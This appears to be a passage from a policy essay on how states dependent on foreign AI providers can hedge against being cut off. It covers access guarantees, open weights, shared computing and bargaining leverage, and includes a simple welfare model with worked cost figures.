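Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states combine access guarantees, domestic inference, retained open weights, shared regional computing and skilled people. Each addresses a different weakness, though some conflict with each other.

Access guarantees would cost little money. A dependent state would ask Washington to publish its criteria for restrictions, consult before imposing them, exempt allies and offer remedies. A contract with the developer would rarely help, because the developer has to obey its own government. Only Washington can give these guarantees, and a later administration could withdraw them.

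Experts at a June 2026 workshop held by Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment had similar doubts. Stanford FSI's summary of the discussion, *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, concludes that the United States is often not seen as a credible long-term partner. The workshop took place five days after the order against Fable and Mythos, which may have worsened the mood. Washington could use an existing programme to rebuild trust. In April the Commerce Department invited American companies to apply for federal support in selling chips, cloud services and models abroad as a package (CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026)). CNAS later advised making access to American AI more predictable, because few governments will accept total dependence on it.

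Domestic inference is more credible because it runs on machines the state controls, but even a fairly rich state can meet only part of its needs this way. Britain has committed £2 billion to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030, yet British users lost access to Fable in June like everyone else.

Woodward and Rogoyski also advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably one in the United States and one in China, plus an open model at home. Following this advice can conflict with an access guarantee. The UAE had to limit its cooperation with China to get American chips, and a state that gives up Chinese suppliers depends more on American law. Open weights ease the conflict because a government can use a Chinese model without buying anything from China. The UAE did this when it built K2 Think on Alibaba's Qwen.

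Keeping copies of open weights is by far the cheapest part of the strategy and the hardest to revoke. The United States follows similar advice: a presidential memorandum of June 2026 told its national-security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models from several suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems.

Sharing a regional computer reduces the cost for each country, but one country has to host it. In a crisis the host could serve its own ministries first, so its neighbours would still depend on another country, though a closer one. An agreement on how to divide the chips in an emergency would help, especially if each member also kept a small system at home.

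A foreign government cannot switch off an engineer's skills, but the engineer can leave. According to figures cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, so other countries may find it easier to keep their graduates than they did ten years ago. Training people takes years, so it is of little use to a government that is cut off next month.

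### What dependent states can offer or withhold

Few dependent states can threaten to withhold something AI companies need. The Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and Japan are best placed to do so because they make essential machines, memory or chips. But their firms use American technology and sell to American customers, so Washington can pressure them in return. An export ban would also hurt those firms immediately.

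Withholding energy or land is a weaker threat, because a company that hasn't started building can choose another country. The host gains leverage once the data centre is running, since the company cannot move the building or its electricity supply. But other investors will notice if the host uses that leverage to change the terms. Stanford FSI similarly suggests that all these kinds of leverage may be a "depreciating asset". A country may be able to use its position only once before its customers find alternatives.

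In November 2026, Gulf funds were reportedly discussing whether to join a $20 billion to $30 billion funding round for OpenAI (Lee 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). A stake in OpenAI would give the company a reason to lobby for an export licence for Abu Dhabi, though it wouldn't entitle Abu Dhabi to one. Both sides would also lose more if relations broke down.

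Large markets have some influence for the same reason. American developers earn a growing part of their revenue from users abroad, so they are reluctant to withdraw. The June order showed that this reluctance doesn't bind their government. The EU could threaten to buy less American AI, but European companies would feel the loss immediately. The threat would be more believable if those companies had tested an alternative.

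Military help may have achieved more than any of these. In July 2026 Washington approved large purchases of advanced chips by the UAE, which had wanted them for years. The approval came after the UAE actively helped the American campaign in the Middle East, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised by the Russian site ServerNews. The timing suggests a reward, though the UAE had also offered investment and limits on Chinese technology.

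Coalitions of middle powers have so far gained computing capacity but little bargaining power. EU countries share supercomputers and are planning gigafactories together. The UAE has paid for a supercomputer in India, but the machine uses American chips and so still needs American approval. No group of dependent states is publicly known to have jointly won better terms of access. President Macron's talks about access for trusted partners did not produce an exception for allies before Washington lifted the June order.

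A larger idea is a "third stack", in which middle powers would agree on common standards and buy open models and varied hardware together. Stanford FSI thinks it could work only if they pooled their purchasing power. Washington would have a reason to offer individual members a better deal, and each would be tempted to accept.

### Is autonomy worth the price?

Singh and Sengupta, who work for the consultancy Accenture, argue that managed interdependence serves countries better than isolation. Their model gives a country's welfare as

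W = αS + (1 − α)g ln(1 + kO) − λpO

S is the control a country gains by spending on data, compute, models and local norms. O is its openness to foreign technology, from 0 to 1, and α is the weight it gives to control. The numbers g and k set the benefits of openness, and λp is the cost of exposure. The best level of openness, if it falls between 0 and 1, is

O = (1 − α)g / λp − 1/k

For example, with α = 0.5, g = 1, k = 4 and λp = 0.5, the best level of openness is 0.75. If the losses from exposure double, the best level falls to 0.25, which is much less open but still short of isolation.

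The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Each increase in openness brings a smaller benefit but adds the same amount of harm, so the model was likely from the start to favor a moderate level of openness. Real exposure may do almost no harm for years and then a great deal in one week. The model also leaves out the other government, which may be more willing to make threats when it sees that a country has no fallback.

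Preparing an open model as a fallback can be worthwhile even when a cut-off is unlikely, while full autonomy may cost too much unless the risk is much higher. In the earlier bargaining example, where access is worth 100 a year, a three-year cut-off costs a state 250 with a poor fallback and 70 with a good open model. If preparing the open model costs 2 a year, it pays for itself when the chance of such a cut-off is above about 1 percent a year. Full autonomy that prevented the whole loss but cost 50 a year would be worth buying only if that chance were above 20 percent.

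A state can easily lose more by adopting AI slowly than by risking a cut-off with a poor fallback. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the Tony Blair Institute's view that states will fall behind mainly by failing to use the AI available to them. If full use of AI is worth 100 a year, a state that gets only half of that value loses 50 every year. A state that uses AI fully but has a poor fallback, and faces a one-in-ten chance each year of a three-year cut-off, loses 25 a year on average. Most ministries would therefore be wrong to wait for a fully domestic system.

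Averages are less reassuring for hospitals, power grids and armies, because a cut-off is most likely during a crisis, when they need their systems most. A cut-off also becomes more disruptive as AI use grows. A tax office that has replaced half its clerks with AI, for example, could not easily go back. Governments therefore have a reason to build the fallback as they adopt the technology, starting with the services whose interruption would do the most harm.

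States can often meet specific needs with modest models. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, the open model from Switzerland's universities, to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that the fine-tuned model does this better than Meta's Llama Scout, although Apertus is well behind the frontier in general ability.
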